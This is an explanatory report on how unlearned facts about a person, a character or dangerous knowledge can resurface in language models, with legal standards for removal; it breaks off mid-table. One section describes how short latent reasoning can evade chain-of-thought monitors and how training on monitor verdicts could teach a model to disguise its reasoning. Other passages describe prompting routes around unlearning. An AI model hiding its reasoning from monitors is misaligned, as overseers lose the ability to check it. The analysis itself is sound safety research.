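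The researchers used 17 relations, so the three possibilities differ greatly. Earlier work had suggested that a model can store about two bits per parameter. Given that limit, the results best fitted two copies of each fact, but suggested a single copy when the models wrote out the intermediate step. This evidence is indirect, and Johnston and colleagues could not find the intermediate answers in the models' internal activity. Still, the two-copy account explains why written reasoning helps so much. Once a model has written "Mara Teld", it processes her name from the first layer again and can use the ordinary copy of each fact.

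If this is right, a model should combine well-known facts more easily than obscure ones. A famous person's career comes up in many contexts, including texts that mention it by way of another fact, so training has more chances to store it where the upper layers can use it. A model may have learned about Teld's post from a single plain sentence, in which case it would likely fail an indirect question about her even before any unlearning.

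### Models that use their layers twice

One way around the problem is to run the same layers again, so that the second lookup can use the facts stored for the first. This model, called a looped transformer, computes f(f(A, r₁), r₂) with a single store of facts. When Zhang and colleagues looped their small model, accuracy rose from near chance to 97% on questions where the first fact had appeared in two-hop questions before but the second had not, and to 84% where neither had. On questions in ordinary language, accuracy reached 79% and 66%, respectively.

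Looping isn't always enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used a harder test, in which the linking entity had never appeared in any two-hop question during training. They also trained their models to predict every word, as real language models are, not only the answers. A standard transformer and an ordinary looped one both answered almost none of the questions. Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that pass the linking entity to the second round as an ordinary word. Two of the three versions were almost perfectly accurate when trained only on answers. When training covered every word, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model could still recall both facts.

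Among commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to be a large step forward. In September 2026, Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten questions, with reasoning switched off. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The questions identify the inventor only as the person an airport is named after, and each version describes the airport's city less directly than the last.

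| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river flowing through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river flowing through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was small, and the table shows questions Subramani picked as instructive, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports much better performance on tasks that need several sequential steps, including chained lookups.

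Subramani suspects that looping explains the improvement, but Raschka treats Astra's architecture as partly rumor, so the cause is uncertain. Either way, the 37–64% that Detkov and colleagues found for open models is not an upper limit for every model in use.

### When only the name is missing

Suppose someone removes the words "Mara Teld" from every training text but leaves the rest. A model trained on the result could still combine the remaining remarks about the director of the Orvel garden into a profile of one woman, but it could not recover a name that appears nowhere. In the city experiment, GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, and the new training only connected a code to it. To connect the profile to "Mara Teld" in the same way, the model would have to know the name from somewhere else, such as an overlooked page or an earlier round of training, along with enough facts about her to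 match the name to the profile.

Removing the name therefore protects obscure people better than famous ones. A model that already knows a celebrity may need only a modest number of clues, as the 90 attributes suggest. GPT-3.5 trained on about 5,000 statements for each city, far more than the web is likely to contain about a botanist.

Cutting the name can remove the connection a model needs to answer a two-hop question. Suppose one page said "Mara Teld directs the Orvel garden" and another said "Mara Teld named a moss after her sister". Without the name, nothing in either page shows that they are about the same woman, so a model could learn both facts and have no way to connect them. A sentence that mentions both the garden and the moss would still connect them after the cut.

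If a developer replaces the name everywhere with the same placeholder, such as "Person 4471", the placeholder connects the pages just as the name did and gives the model a label under which to collect clues, like the codes in the city experiment. Deleting the name, or using a different placeholder on each page, would avoid this, although nobody in these studies compared the options.

### What a failed answer leaves open

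A model that fails an indirect question about Teld with reasoning switched off may have lost one of the two facts it needs, or it may have both but be unable to combine them. Detkov and colleagues could tell which because they had tested each fact separately. Without that check, a failure to combine the facts looks the same as successful unlearning.

The risk of mistaking a failure to combine facts for forgetting is greatest with small models, and most of the unlearning experiments described so far used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Allen-Zhu's results suggest that models of this size may fail to combine two facts even without unlearning. A method that seems to stop a small model from answering indirect questions might not stop a larger one.

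Testing a model with only one wording of a question also gives weak evidence of whether it can combine clues. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on simple relations that they had seen only in training. For example, a model that had learned that a is less than b and b is less than c was asked whether a is less than c. The models mostly did better than chance, but not consistently. The right answer often became clear only when the researchers asked the question in several ways.

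A user can also try to get around the failure without technical skill, either by switching reasoning on or by asking who named the moss and then asking which garden that person directs. If both facts are still in the model and it can retrieve each one, either approach may succeed where the single question failed.

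## Can a forgotten entity be rebuilt from the prompt or from general knowledge?

The unlearned models described so far gave away a forgotten entity because they had kept something about it in their parameters. A model that has kept nothing can still talk about the entity, using the user's description in the prompt and its own general knowledge. How much it can recover depends mostly on the kind of fact, since a capable model can work out a theorem again but can't work out Mara Teld's date of birth by reasoning.

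### Tigers without the word

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use animals to explain how removed knowledge can return through the prompt. They imagine a model that knows a few basic features and builds three definitions from them:

- an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat
- a cat that is big and striped is a tiger
- an animal that is big and striped and gallops is a zebra.

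Even if a developer removes "tiger" from a model perfectly, a user can write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The model still has the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat", so it can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete one of those concepts. Without "big" or "striped", the model would also lose its concept of zebras, and without "cat" it could no longer discuss cats.

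Shumailov and colleagues call this return "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and x a question about the removed topic, then with a suitable prompt

M(x) ≈ M̂(prompt + x).

A reference model retrained without any text on tigers has the same weakness. It would still learn about cats from texts on cats and about stripes from texts on zebras, so it would understand the definition just as well. No unlearning method can remove more knowledge of tigers than leaving them out of training does.

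Even a stricter definition of forgetting doesn't limit what a model can do with a prompt. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) reserves "unlearning" for matching a model that never trained on any example of the concept, much as entity-level unlearning covers more than a list of sentences. But this definition still concerns only what the model learned in training.

A model can also give a user information that was not in the prompt. In another example from Shumailov and colleagues, a developer removes every text that uses the word "bomb". A user who describes a substance with the right properties, under another name, may still get a recipe, because the model has kept enough chemistry to derive one. The researchers conclude that developers who want to forbid such content also need to filter prompts and answers. Their paper is an argument with no experiments, and it explicitly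 leaves out the original purpose of unlearning, which was to protect people's privacy.

For most real topics, the formula overstates what a prompt can restore. A prompt restores only what it contains and what the model can infer from that and its remaining knowledge. For example, a definition of "tiger" doesn't include the number of tigers living in the wild, and the model can't infer that number from what it knows about cats and stripes.

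### Reading about a subject they never studied

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models that knew little of the biology relevant to biological weapons, because they filtered it out of the data before training. Their stronger filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. They trained the models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

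The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed biology when they had to score each possible answer separately, without comparing the options. Their general knowledge showed no visible damage. Their ignorance was also hard to reverse, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject.

The researchers then put the missing information in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, which an expert could answer from memory but a layperson could answer only with the abstract. Given the abstract, both the filtered models and a model trained on unfiltered text did well.

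This confirms the central claim about ununlearning in models that had never learned the material. But the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the test shows that the models could read about the subject, not how far they could reason beyond the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues could close this route by adding a second defense, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a given topic comes up. Filtered models with this addition resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. The protection failed once an attacker both trained the model further on the subject and supplied the abstract. Circuit breaking also works only if something in the model still responds to the topic, so a model that scrambles its activity when given text about an entity can't be wholly ignorant of that entity.

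Some unlearning methods unintentionally stop a model from using facts supplied in the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) applied six methods to two models that had learned about invented authors, then tested them on the removed facts with the relevant information in the prompt. With gradient ascent, GradDiff and RMU, the smaller model's score on these questions fell almost to zero. In one case, the prompt explained how an author from Kuwait drew on the country in books about France, and the RMU model answered by repeating the syllable "den". Only one of the six methods, which trains the model towards replacement answers, largely preserved both models' ability to answer from the prompt, and it was less effective than RMU or NPO at removing the facts.

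Peng and colleagues suggest that penalizing a fact during training suppresses it wherever it appears, including in the prompt. They restored the model's ability to use supplied facts by adding training examples that included such facts in the prompt. A model never trained on these authors could presumably have used the passage, as the filtered biology models did. So ununlearning works best on models that have truly forgotten, and failure to use a supplied fact more likely indicates suppression or damage than thorough removal.

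Whether it is dangerous for a model to recover removed material from the prompt depends partly on who could have written the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model needs a search tool to find the missing passage, a person could use the same tool and read the passage without the model. They also see a benefit for companies that run a model on their own computers, because these companies could give only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

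### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Without a helpful prompt, the model has only its general knowledge, so it matters whether a fact is arbitrary or derivable. A fact is arbitrary if it could easily have been different, given everything else the model knows. Suppose a model knows only that Teld is between 25 and 85 years old, which leaves about 21,900 possible dates of birth. If all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 21,900 ≈ 14.4 bits of information that the model doesn't have. Reasoning can't raise its chance of guessing correctly above about 1 in 21,900.

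A theorem is different because it follows from the axioms. A model that has the axioms has all the information it needs, but still has to derive the theorem.

Many facts, like the Latin name of Teld's moss, fall between the two. Some mechanisms, such as how a pulley reduces effort, follow from basic physics, but others, such as which receptor a virus attaches to, are things somebody had to find by experiment.

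The distinction may help explain a result in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The researchers removed medical text from the training data, either as whole documents or as single tokens, and kept other scientific text. The resulting models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They had not rebuilt medicine from biology and chemistry, perhaps because much of medicine consists of measured facts, such as which drug works for which disease. Weak reasoning could also be the cause, since these were research models and the tests did not call for long derivations.

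Two other findings bear on the zebra argument. Filtering single tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, but did not affect their knowledge of more distant subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the researchers used more computation for training. We would expect the opposite if larger models were deriving what the filter had removed.

### Open problems as a test of derivation

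It is hard to tell whether a model has derived a known theorem or remembered it. Testing the model on an unproved conjecture avoids much of this difficulty, because no training text contains the proof. In this respect, any model tested this way is like one that has had the answer removed.

By this test, AI systems can now derive a great deal. In May 2026, one disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then proved the cycle double cover conjecture in three pages. That conjecture, about covering the connections of a network with loops, had been open for about half a century. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped mathematicians find a short counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture.

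A developer who removes an ordinary theorem from a model like these should therefore expect the model to be able to prove it again when somebody states it, because most known theorems are easier than problems that mathematicians failed to solve for decades. But the systems were given the statement to prove or refute, as a model is when a user asks whether a theorem is true, and coming up with the statement unprompted is harder. The systems could also draw on the whole mathematical literature, whereas a thorough removal would take out the supporting lemmas too.

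*Unlearning as Ablation* proposes a direct test of this but has no results yet. One suggested target is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, an efficient way to find a word in a long text. The tester would remove the algorithm, its explanations and all code that uses it from the model, then ask paraphrased and multi-step questions to check that no trace was left. The tester would then ask the model to design an efficient search from scratch and run the resulting program on hidden test cases.

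In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask models to solve them. Removing the terms makes recall harder, but a model might still recognize the discovery from the puzzle and recall the solution, just as it might recognize Teld from her garden and her moss.

Physics offers weaker evidence, because published test questions may be in the training data. Still, older scores understated how well models could work out answers. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers marked wrong on physics tests and found that only 12 were physics errors by the models. After they corrected the flawed questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%.

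### A model from 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of derivation. He suggests training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). He intends this as a test of human-level intelligence, but it would also be an extreme test of forgetting, since the model would be a retrained reference for everything that happened after 1911.

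The attempts so far have used small models. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report on a *Nature* feature, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of its sources.

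This failure is poor evidence about the best current systems. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, Hla's model had only 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text. Researchers can't simply scale it up, because old text is scarce. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens for a model with 7.24 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues used about ten times as many tokens for a slightly smaller model.

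A dataset of old text can also contain later knowledge. Another team, which included the computer scientist Nick Levine, trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Some documents were misdated, and others had picked up later material when libraries digitized them. To keep out later knowledge, Luo and colleagues limited their model's answers to vocabulary from historical documents even when training it to follow instructions. Enforcing a date cutoff is hard, so removing every trace of one botanist from the web will be hard too.

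Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models would fail Hassabis's test for a deeper reason, which is that they could not come up with the premises of general relativity. Deduction draws conclusions from premises and induction finds rules in many examples, but general relativity needed new premises when there was little data to suggest them. Einstein found one by imagining a closed elevator in space. A passenger who sees a dropped apple fall can't tell whether gravity is pulling it down or the elevator is accelerating upwards. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly deduce the rest of the theory from Einstein's premises.

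One experiment in 张's report supports the concern. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them but produced a different, faulty law of gravity for each. However, Mullainathan calls the disproof of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions, though it still combined ideas already in the literature. Whether a large model could make Einstein's leap is an open question, and Zahavy's phrase "structurally incapable" is stronger than the evidence supports.

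For unlearning, whether a model can come up with the premise itself matters less than it seems to, because a user can supply it by describing the elevator in the prompt. The model then only has to deduce what follows. Hla's small model made no progress even when given the elevator, but a leading model seems much less likely to fail.

### Does extra work make the model safer?

Removing a fact can be useful even when the model can derive it again. A model that remembers an answer can give it at once, but deriving it usually requires writing out many steps. The model can make a mistake at any step, and a monitor reading the steps may notice what the model is doing and stop it. If a derivation takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

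The difficulty of rebuilding a forgotten entity offers less protection when answers are easy to check. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct rises to about 99%, and a proof checker or laboratory test can identify the correct answer.

A monitor can read only what the model writes. GPT-6 Astra can apparently combine four or five facts without writing anything, so short derivations may leave no text to check. An imperfect monitor will also miss some longer ones by chance. If developers then train the model on the monitor's results, they will reward any reasoning the monitor missed, and the model may learn to disguise its reasoning.

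This last danger is avoidable if the developer doesn't use the monitor's verdicts in training, because stopping a reasoning trace doesn't change the model's parameters and so creates no pressure to hide anything. Users can still produce a similar effect by trying many prompts and sharing the ones that work. And nobody can impose a monitor on people who download the model and run it themselves.

A developer might instead try to weaken the reasoning that lets a model rebuild the entity, but the loss of useful ability would outweigh the benefit. Wang and colleagues found that unlearning with RMU or NPO significantly reduced reasoning models' accuracy on hard mathematics and science tests.

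So the extra work is a real obstacle when the derivation is long, the answer is hard to check and the company runs the model itself. It does little to hinder a short proof. It doesn't apply to arbitrary facts, because they have no derivation to slow down.

### How much of Mara Teld could come back?

By this standard, most facts about a person are arbitrary. Suppose the model's parameters contain no mention of Teld, and the deductions discussed earlier can't lead to her from any surviving fact about her sister or the garden.

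| Part of Teld | What the model would need |
|---|---|
| Her name | A prompt or a search result that contains it |
| Her date of birth | A prompt or a search result that contains it |
| Her choice to name the moss after her sister | The same, since she could have chosen a teacher or a mountain |
| The second word of the moss's Latin name | The sister's first name and the rules of botanical Latin |
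| What she does at work | Her job title and general knowledge of botanical gardens |

Unlearning can help Teld most in the first three rows, because better reasoning in future models won't recover these facts. It can't prevent the search result, because many assistants can look things up on the web. If Teld's biography is online, a description of her will lead to her name however thoroughly the developer has removed her from the model's parameters.

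The model can recover the last two rows, but it is less clear that this recovers Teld. In the animal example, anything that is a big, striped cat is a tiger, so a model that has the definition has recovered the whole concept. But "director of the Orvel garden" doesn't define Teld, because if she retires, the description will fit her successor instead. The model uses the description to build a typical garden director with whatever particulars the user typed in, and it would have built the same figure for anyone else who held the job.

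That may not comfort her much. As long as she is the garden's only director, readers will take whatever the model infers about "the director" to be about her, even without her name. If the model guesses from similar people that she has a bad back, the guess is about her even if it is wrong. Forgetting can also make such guesses less accurate. A model that retains her biography might correctly describe her as a self-taught botanist, while one that has lost it may confidently describe her as having a doctorate, because most people who run botanical gardens seem to have one.

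## Which of these abilities should removal take away?

Which abilities removal should take away depends on why somebody wants it. Mara Teld has good reason to object if a model names her from a description. The owner of Spider-Man has much less reason to object, because copyright law doesn't forbid recognizing a character. A developer could use any of three general standards to decide which abilities to remove.

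### Three standards

- **Retraining standard:** the model may keep any ability that a model trained without the forget set would have.
- **Outcome standard:** removal has failed if a user can still get the information from the model, by any route.
- **Association standard:** the model must lose the stored links between the entity and the facts about it, in both directions, but may reason freely about text that the user supplies.

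The table applies them to the four routes to Teld.

| Route | Retraining | Outcome | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored link from description to name | Close, if the forget set covers it | Close | Close |
| Deduction from other stored facts | Leave open | Close | Close where a step involves her |
| Description supplied in the prompt | Leave open | Close | Leave open |
| Derivation from general principles | Leave open | Close | Leave open |

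Most unlearning research starts from the retraining standard, and Bogen and colleagues report that researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard". Retraining is appealing because data can't have influenced a model that never saw them. But the result depends on what goes into the forget set. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete pictures of someone should cover family photographs, or pictures where the person is only in the background. Text raises the same problem, because a search for Teld's name misses passages that only describe her.

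Shumailov and colleagues come closest to the outcome standard. They conclude from their tiger example that developers who want to forbid a subject also need filters. Deep unlearning applies the same standard only to deductions.

The association standard is a reconstruction from two published positions, and nobody appears to have published it in this form. Peng and colleagues want unlearning to erase a model's own memory of a fact but preserve its ability to use the fact when a prompt supplies it. Their concern is harmless but protected material, such as copyrighted chapters or a user's own records. The requirement that the model lose the fact in both directions comes from *Concept Unlearning*, since Peng and colleagues don't specify it.

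The association standard also blocks any deduction that reaches Teld's name through a chain of stored facts, because the last step in the chain connects her to something, and the standard removes every such connection. In the chain from the moss to Ilse to Mara, the model would keep the fact that the moss honors Ilse but lose the fact that Ilse's sister is Mara.

The standard also has to cover the person, not only the name. Suppose a model is asked which garden the botanist with the moss directs, and it answers "the Orvel garden". It hasn't used Teld's name, but it has connected one fact about her to another.

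### Removing data and controlling answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression can't replace each other. Removal works on training data, where a developer can find and delete a particular image, but it doesn't reach latent information, the patterns a model learns across many examples.

Their main example is Spider-Man. Suppose a developer deletes every protected image of him and retrains the model. The new model may still draw a recognizable Spider-Man by generalizing from what remains, such as photographs of people in Halloween costumes. The developer could also delete comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but the model would lose far more than Spider-Man.

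Something similar happened with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images whose Creative Commons licenses permit reuse. Its training data contained no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse but did include people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model still produced a picture that a court might consider too similar to the original.

Suppression has the opposite weakness. A filter can block the picture but leaves the information in the parameters, so it probably wouldn't satisfy a law that required a company to delete training data. Neither method controls how people use an answer, and both can unintentionally damage other knowledge.

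Bogen and colleagues conclude that developers must judge each method against a specific law or policy, and that regulators should expect reasonable efforts rather than perfect results. They also suspect that in many cases people mainly care about outputs. That is probably right for copyright and dangerous knowledge, but less clear for personal data, because some people object to a company having the information at all.

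### What people mean by "forget"

The word "forgetting" is itself ambiguous, as Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, argue from a philosophical point of view. It can mean that a model

- never had the information, or lost it so completely that it might as well never have had it
- lost it imperfectly, so that it may resurface
- still has it but doesn't act on it.

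Most unlearning research aims for partial loss of knowledge, while filters only stop the model from using the knowledge it has. Aslam and colleagues argue that a person can reasonably reject a filter even if it never fails. They compare the filter to a state that records its citizens' movements and promises never to use the records. The citizens object to the state having the records at all.

To decide how much a person can demand, Aslam and colleagues start from the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. We can't expect a friend to erase an embarrassing memory, but a company can retrain a model. Stability AI did this when it removed explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator. But it left in the work of artists who had objected to the previous version's ability to copy their styles. To Aslam and colleagues, this shows that companies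 sometimes choose not to retrain when they could.

The example shows less about individual requests, because Stability AI retrained once to exclude a whole category of images. No developer could afford to retrain a leading model for each request. Bogen and colleagues mention that a company could collect requests and retrain periodically, but this would still be expensive.

Aslam and colleagues' distinction concerns how thoroughly the information has gone, which doesn't determine what a model can still deduce from other facts.

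Researchers also disagree about what else should change when a model forgets something. Hase, in *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, treats unlearning as a kind of belief revision, which philosophers study to work out how a rational thinker should change beliefs. Giving up one belief often means changing others. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020. Hase asks whether the model should then give a different answer about how many men have held the office, or who was deputy prime minister that year. Hase considers some of these side effects desirable but calls the choice of which ones "highly subjective", and unlearning papers don't seem to address it.

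The three standards differ in what a model may keep. Boris Johnson was prime minister from 2019 to 2022. Under the retraining standard, a model could keep the facts about 2019 and 2021 and infer who held the office in between. Under the outcome standard, it would have to lose those facts too. The reason for the removal might show which standard is right, but nothing about the office itself does.

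### Personal data

Article 4(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the regulation's application consistent across Europe, reads this as including people whom somebody can identify "directly or indirectly" in its opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). So a statement about "the director of the Orvel garden" can be personal data about Teld even without her name. A removal that works only on questions containing her name would leave much of this data in place.

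The right to erasure in Article 17 may or may not extend to trained models, and it has exceptions for legal obligations, the public interest and some research, among others. The EDPB's opinion addresses the narrower question of when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the regulation.

The EDPB rejects the idea that such models are always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to show two things, taking into account all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use:

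- the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training data is insignificant
- the chance of obtaining such data by asking the model questions, even by accident, is insignificant.

The data don't have to be accurate. The EDPB notes that a model may also yield false personal data that it has inferred statistically.

This is close to the outcome standard, but it disregards far-fetched methods and covers only people whose data the developer used in training. If a model that wasn't trained on Teld's data guesses at her health from a user's description, that guess doesn't count against the model's anonymity. The GDPR still applies to personal data that a company collects while people use the model. So the EDPB treats what a model has stored separately from what a user supplies, as the association standard does.

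Rulings on search engines suggest a weaker requirement. Aslam and colleagues recount that in 2014 Mario Costeja González won a case that made Google stop listing outdated information about his past financial difficulties. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice described the duty in terms of searches for a person's name. The page can stay online, and other searches can still lead to it. By analogy, a developer might only need to suppress answers to direct questions.

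But the analogy is imperfect, because a search for "director of the Orvel garden" leads to a page that somebody else published, whereas a model that answers the question itself produces Teld's name. The phrase "directly or indirectly" also supports covering reverse questions more strongly than these rulings support exempting them.

Regulators are still working on the details. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft with a public comment period ending October 30, 2026. According to Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'*, the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another under the draft, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify someone. A description of Teld might identify her to a botanical society with a list of garden directors but not to a hotel chain. Another draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in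 the context of generative AI* (2026), includes filters that prevent certain categories of data from being collected.

The UK regulator published its expectations for developers of generative models on October 8, 2026. They cover people's rights over their data (Jameson, *Mind the gap*). Ten large developers have changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). But the regulator accepts that getting people's details out of a model that has already learned them is still an open problem.

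The association standard seems to fit someone like Teld best. It covers reverse and indirect questions, and it still lets a gardener paste in Teld's public biography and ask for a summary. It doesn't cover guesses about Teld's health, so a company should suppress those separately.

It is less clear how far removal should go in preventing such guesses. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if a person's only complaint is that a company used her data without consent, inferences from other people's properly obtained data may be acceptable. California's privacy regulators are stricter and treat inferences about consumers as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile.

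### A copyrighted character

US copyright law protects original expression, such as a drawing or a paragraph, but not the ideas and facts in it. An output can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to protected expression. If a user asks which superhero got his powers from a spider bite, the answer "Spider-Man" only states a fact about the comics, so a developer concerned about copyright has little reason to stop the model from recognizing the character.

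The developer may even need that ability. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a filter has to recognize Spider-Man to block him. The filter would still need information about his appearance even if the model had forgotten him completely.

The outcome standard fits this purpose best, provided that it targets copies rather than knowledge. It will still be hard to apply, because courts have no formula for substantial similarity and a parody of Spider-Man may be fair use. A filter broad enough to catch every copy would probably also block parodies and other superheroes in red and blue.

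The retraining standard isn't enough, as CommonCanvas shows. A company might still hope to use it as a defense in court by retraining its model without an artist's work and showing that the new model draws much the same picture, since the law doesn't punish people for independently creating something similar. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the data, so the new model isn't necessarily independent of the artist. Two training runs on identical data can also produce different pictures, which makes any comparison unreliable.

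Sometimes the owner complains that a company copied the work to train on it. Whether that is fair use depends on the case. If a court orders the company to remove the copies, the retraining standard is the right one, and the model can still recognize the character from what it learned from other sources. Eldan and Russinovich's attempt to make a model forget Hogwarts went further than either complaint requires.

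### Dangerous knowledge

For dangerous knowledge, the outcome is what matters. A model that helps someone make a poison does the same harm whether it remembered the recipe or derived it.

Unlearning alone can't meet this standard. Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example of information dangerous enough in itself for a developer to delete. But high school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and deleting all high school chemistry would be excessive.

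The danger also depends on the user. One person may already have a recipe and need help understanding a step, while another may lack only one detail that is harmless by itself. A more workable version of the outcome standard would therefore measure how much the model adds to what the user could do with a library and a search engine.

Removing all of a model's ability to recognize a dangerous substance from a description can make it less safe. If a user describes the substance without naming it and asks for help with one stage of its production, a model that no longer recognizes it could explain the chemistry without refusing. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the knowledge in a separate filter that users can't query.

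Developers can't rely on a filter for a model that people download and run themselves, because those people don't have to use it. Removing the knowledge before release therefore matters more for these models, even though users can put some of it back through the prompt.

### Correcting a falsehood

Aslam and colleagues imagine that anonymous forum posts falsely accuse a man named Dorian of fraud. The posts are later deleted, but a language model has already been trained on them. It repeats the accusation when someone asks about Dorian, even if the question is unrelated to it. Dorian wants the model to forget the accusation but still describe him as an innovative entrepreneur and a skilled gardener.

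Here the developer has to remove only the claim that Dorian committed fraud. The developer should remove the link between Dorian and the fraud in both directions, so that the model doesn't name him when someone asks which entrepreneur committed fraud. The model can still name him when someone describes his real work.

Deciding which side effects removal should have is easier here than in Hase's example. If the model also learned from the posts that investors should avoid Dorian, that belief should go too, because its only support was false. A belief with independent support can stay.

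The retraining standard works well for Dorian because the accusation never spread beyond those posts. It works less well for a popular myth, since nobody can find every text that repeats or relies on it. In that case, the developer may have to teach the model the truth. Some laws, such as Virginia's, give people a right to correction as well as deletion. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer could comply with a correction request by replacing the false data and retraining.

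Further training on a correction may not work as easily. Hase notes that language models learn surprising claims more slowly, and questions why they should believe a statement that gives no source. A correction that cites evidence might therefore work better than one that only denies the claim.

Removal should not take away the model's ability to reason from the prompt. If Dorian's lawyer pastes in one of the old posts and asks for help with a reply, the model should be able to read it.

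### Which routes to close for each purpose

The table combines these judgments. For dangerous knowledge, the "name" is that of a substance or method.

| Purpose | Stored link from description to name | Deduction from other stored facts | Description in the prompt | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Close, because a description can identify a person | Close steps that involve the person, but keep facts that concern only others | Leave open, but suppress guesses about sensitive matters | Leave open, because they reveal few personal facts |
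| Copyrighted character | Leave open, because recognizing isn't copying | Leave open, because copyright doesn't protect facts | Suppress outputs that copy the character | Suppress outputs that copy the character |
| Dangerous knowledge | Close in the model, but keep in a filter | Close steps that have few harmless uses | Suppress help with causing harm | Suppress dangerous results, because removal would take ordinary science |
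| False claim | Close for the claim, but keep links to true facts | Close if the conclusion rests only on the claim | Leave open, so that people can discuss and rebut it | Leave open, because a false accusation doesn't follow from them |

The entries for personal data assume a private person. For a politician, the public interest might justify keeping much more.

### An objection to each standard

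If a model's answer harms someone, it doesn't help them to learn that a retrained model would have given the same answer. This is a serious objection to the retraining standard when the information is sensitive. But removing more data would take away facts that other people were free to publish, or the model's ability to reason about them. Suppressing the harmful answer takes away less, so the objection supports adding suppression more than it supports removing further data.

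Taken literally, the outcome standard makes every removal a failure, because a user can paste a fact into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. The standard becomes usable if it covers only means reasonably likely to be used, as the EDPB's does, and ignores whatever the user already knew. It then applies to the whole product, including its filters and web search, so changing the model's parameters can be only part of meeting it.

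The association standard may not correspond to anything inside a network, because the same parameters may serve both memory and reasoning. A tester can still apply it by asking the same question with and without the relevant fact in the prompt and comparing the answers. Peng and colleagues have trained models that largely fail without the fact and succeed with it. They did this for ordinary questions about invented authors, so it remains to be shown that a model can also lose the ability to recall a name from a description and still reason normally about a description that a user provides.

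## What should the model say when it meets the description?

Suppose a developer has removed the link between Mara Teld and her moss, and a user asks "Who named the moss at Orvel?" The model will still reply, but many unlearning methods only make the old answer less likely and don't specify a new one, so the reply could be almost anything. The table compares four possible replies.

| Reply | Is it honest? | Could it harm anyone? | What does it reveal? |
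|---|---|---|---|
| "Jonas Reith" (a wrong name) | No | Yes, if the claim is damaging | Little, because it looks like an ordinary answer |
| Meaningless text | It makes no claim | Sometimes, through fragments of claims | That something is wrong with this topic |
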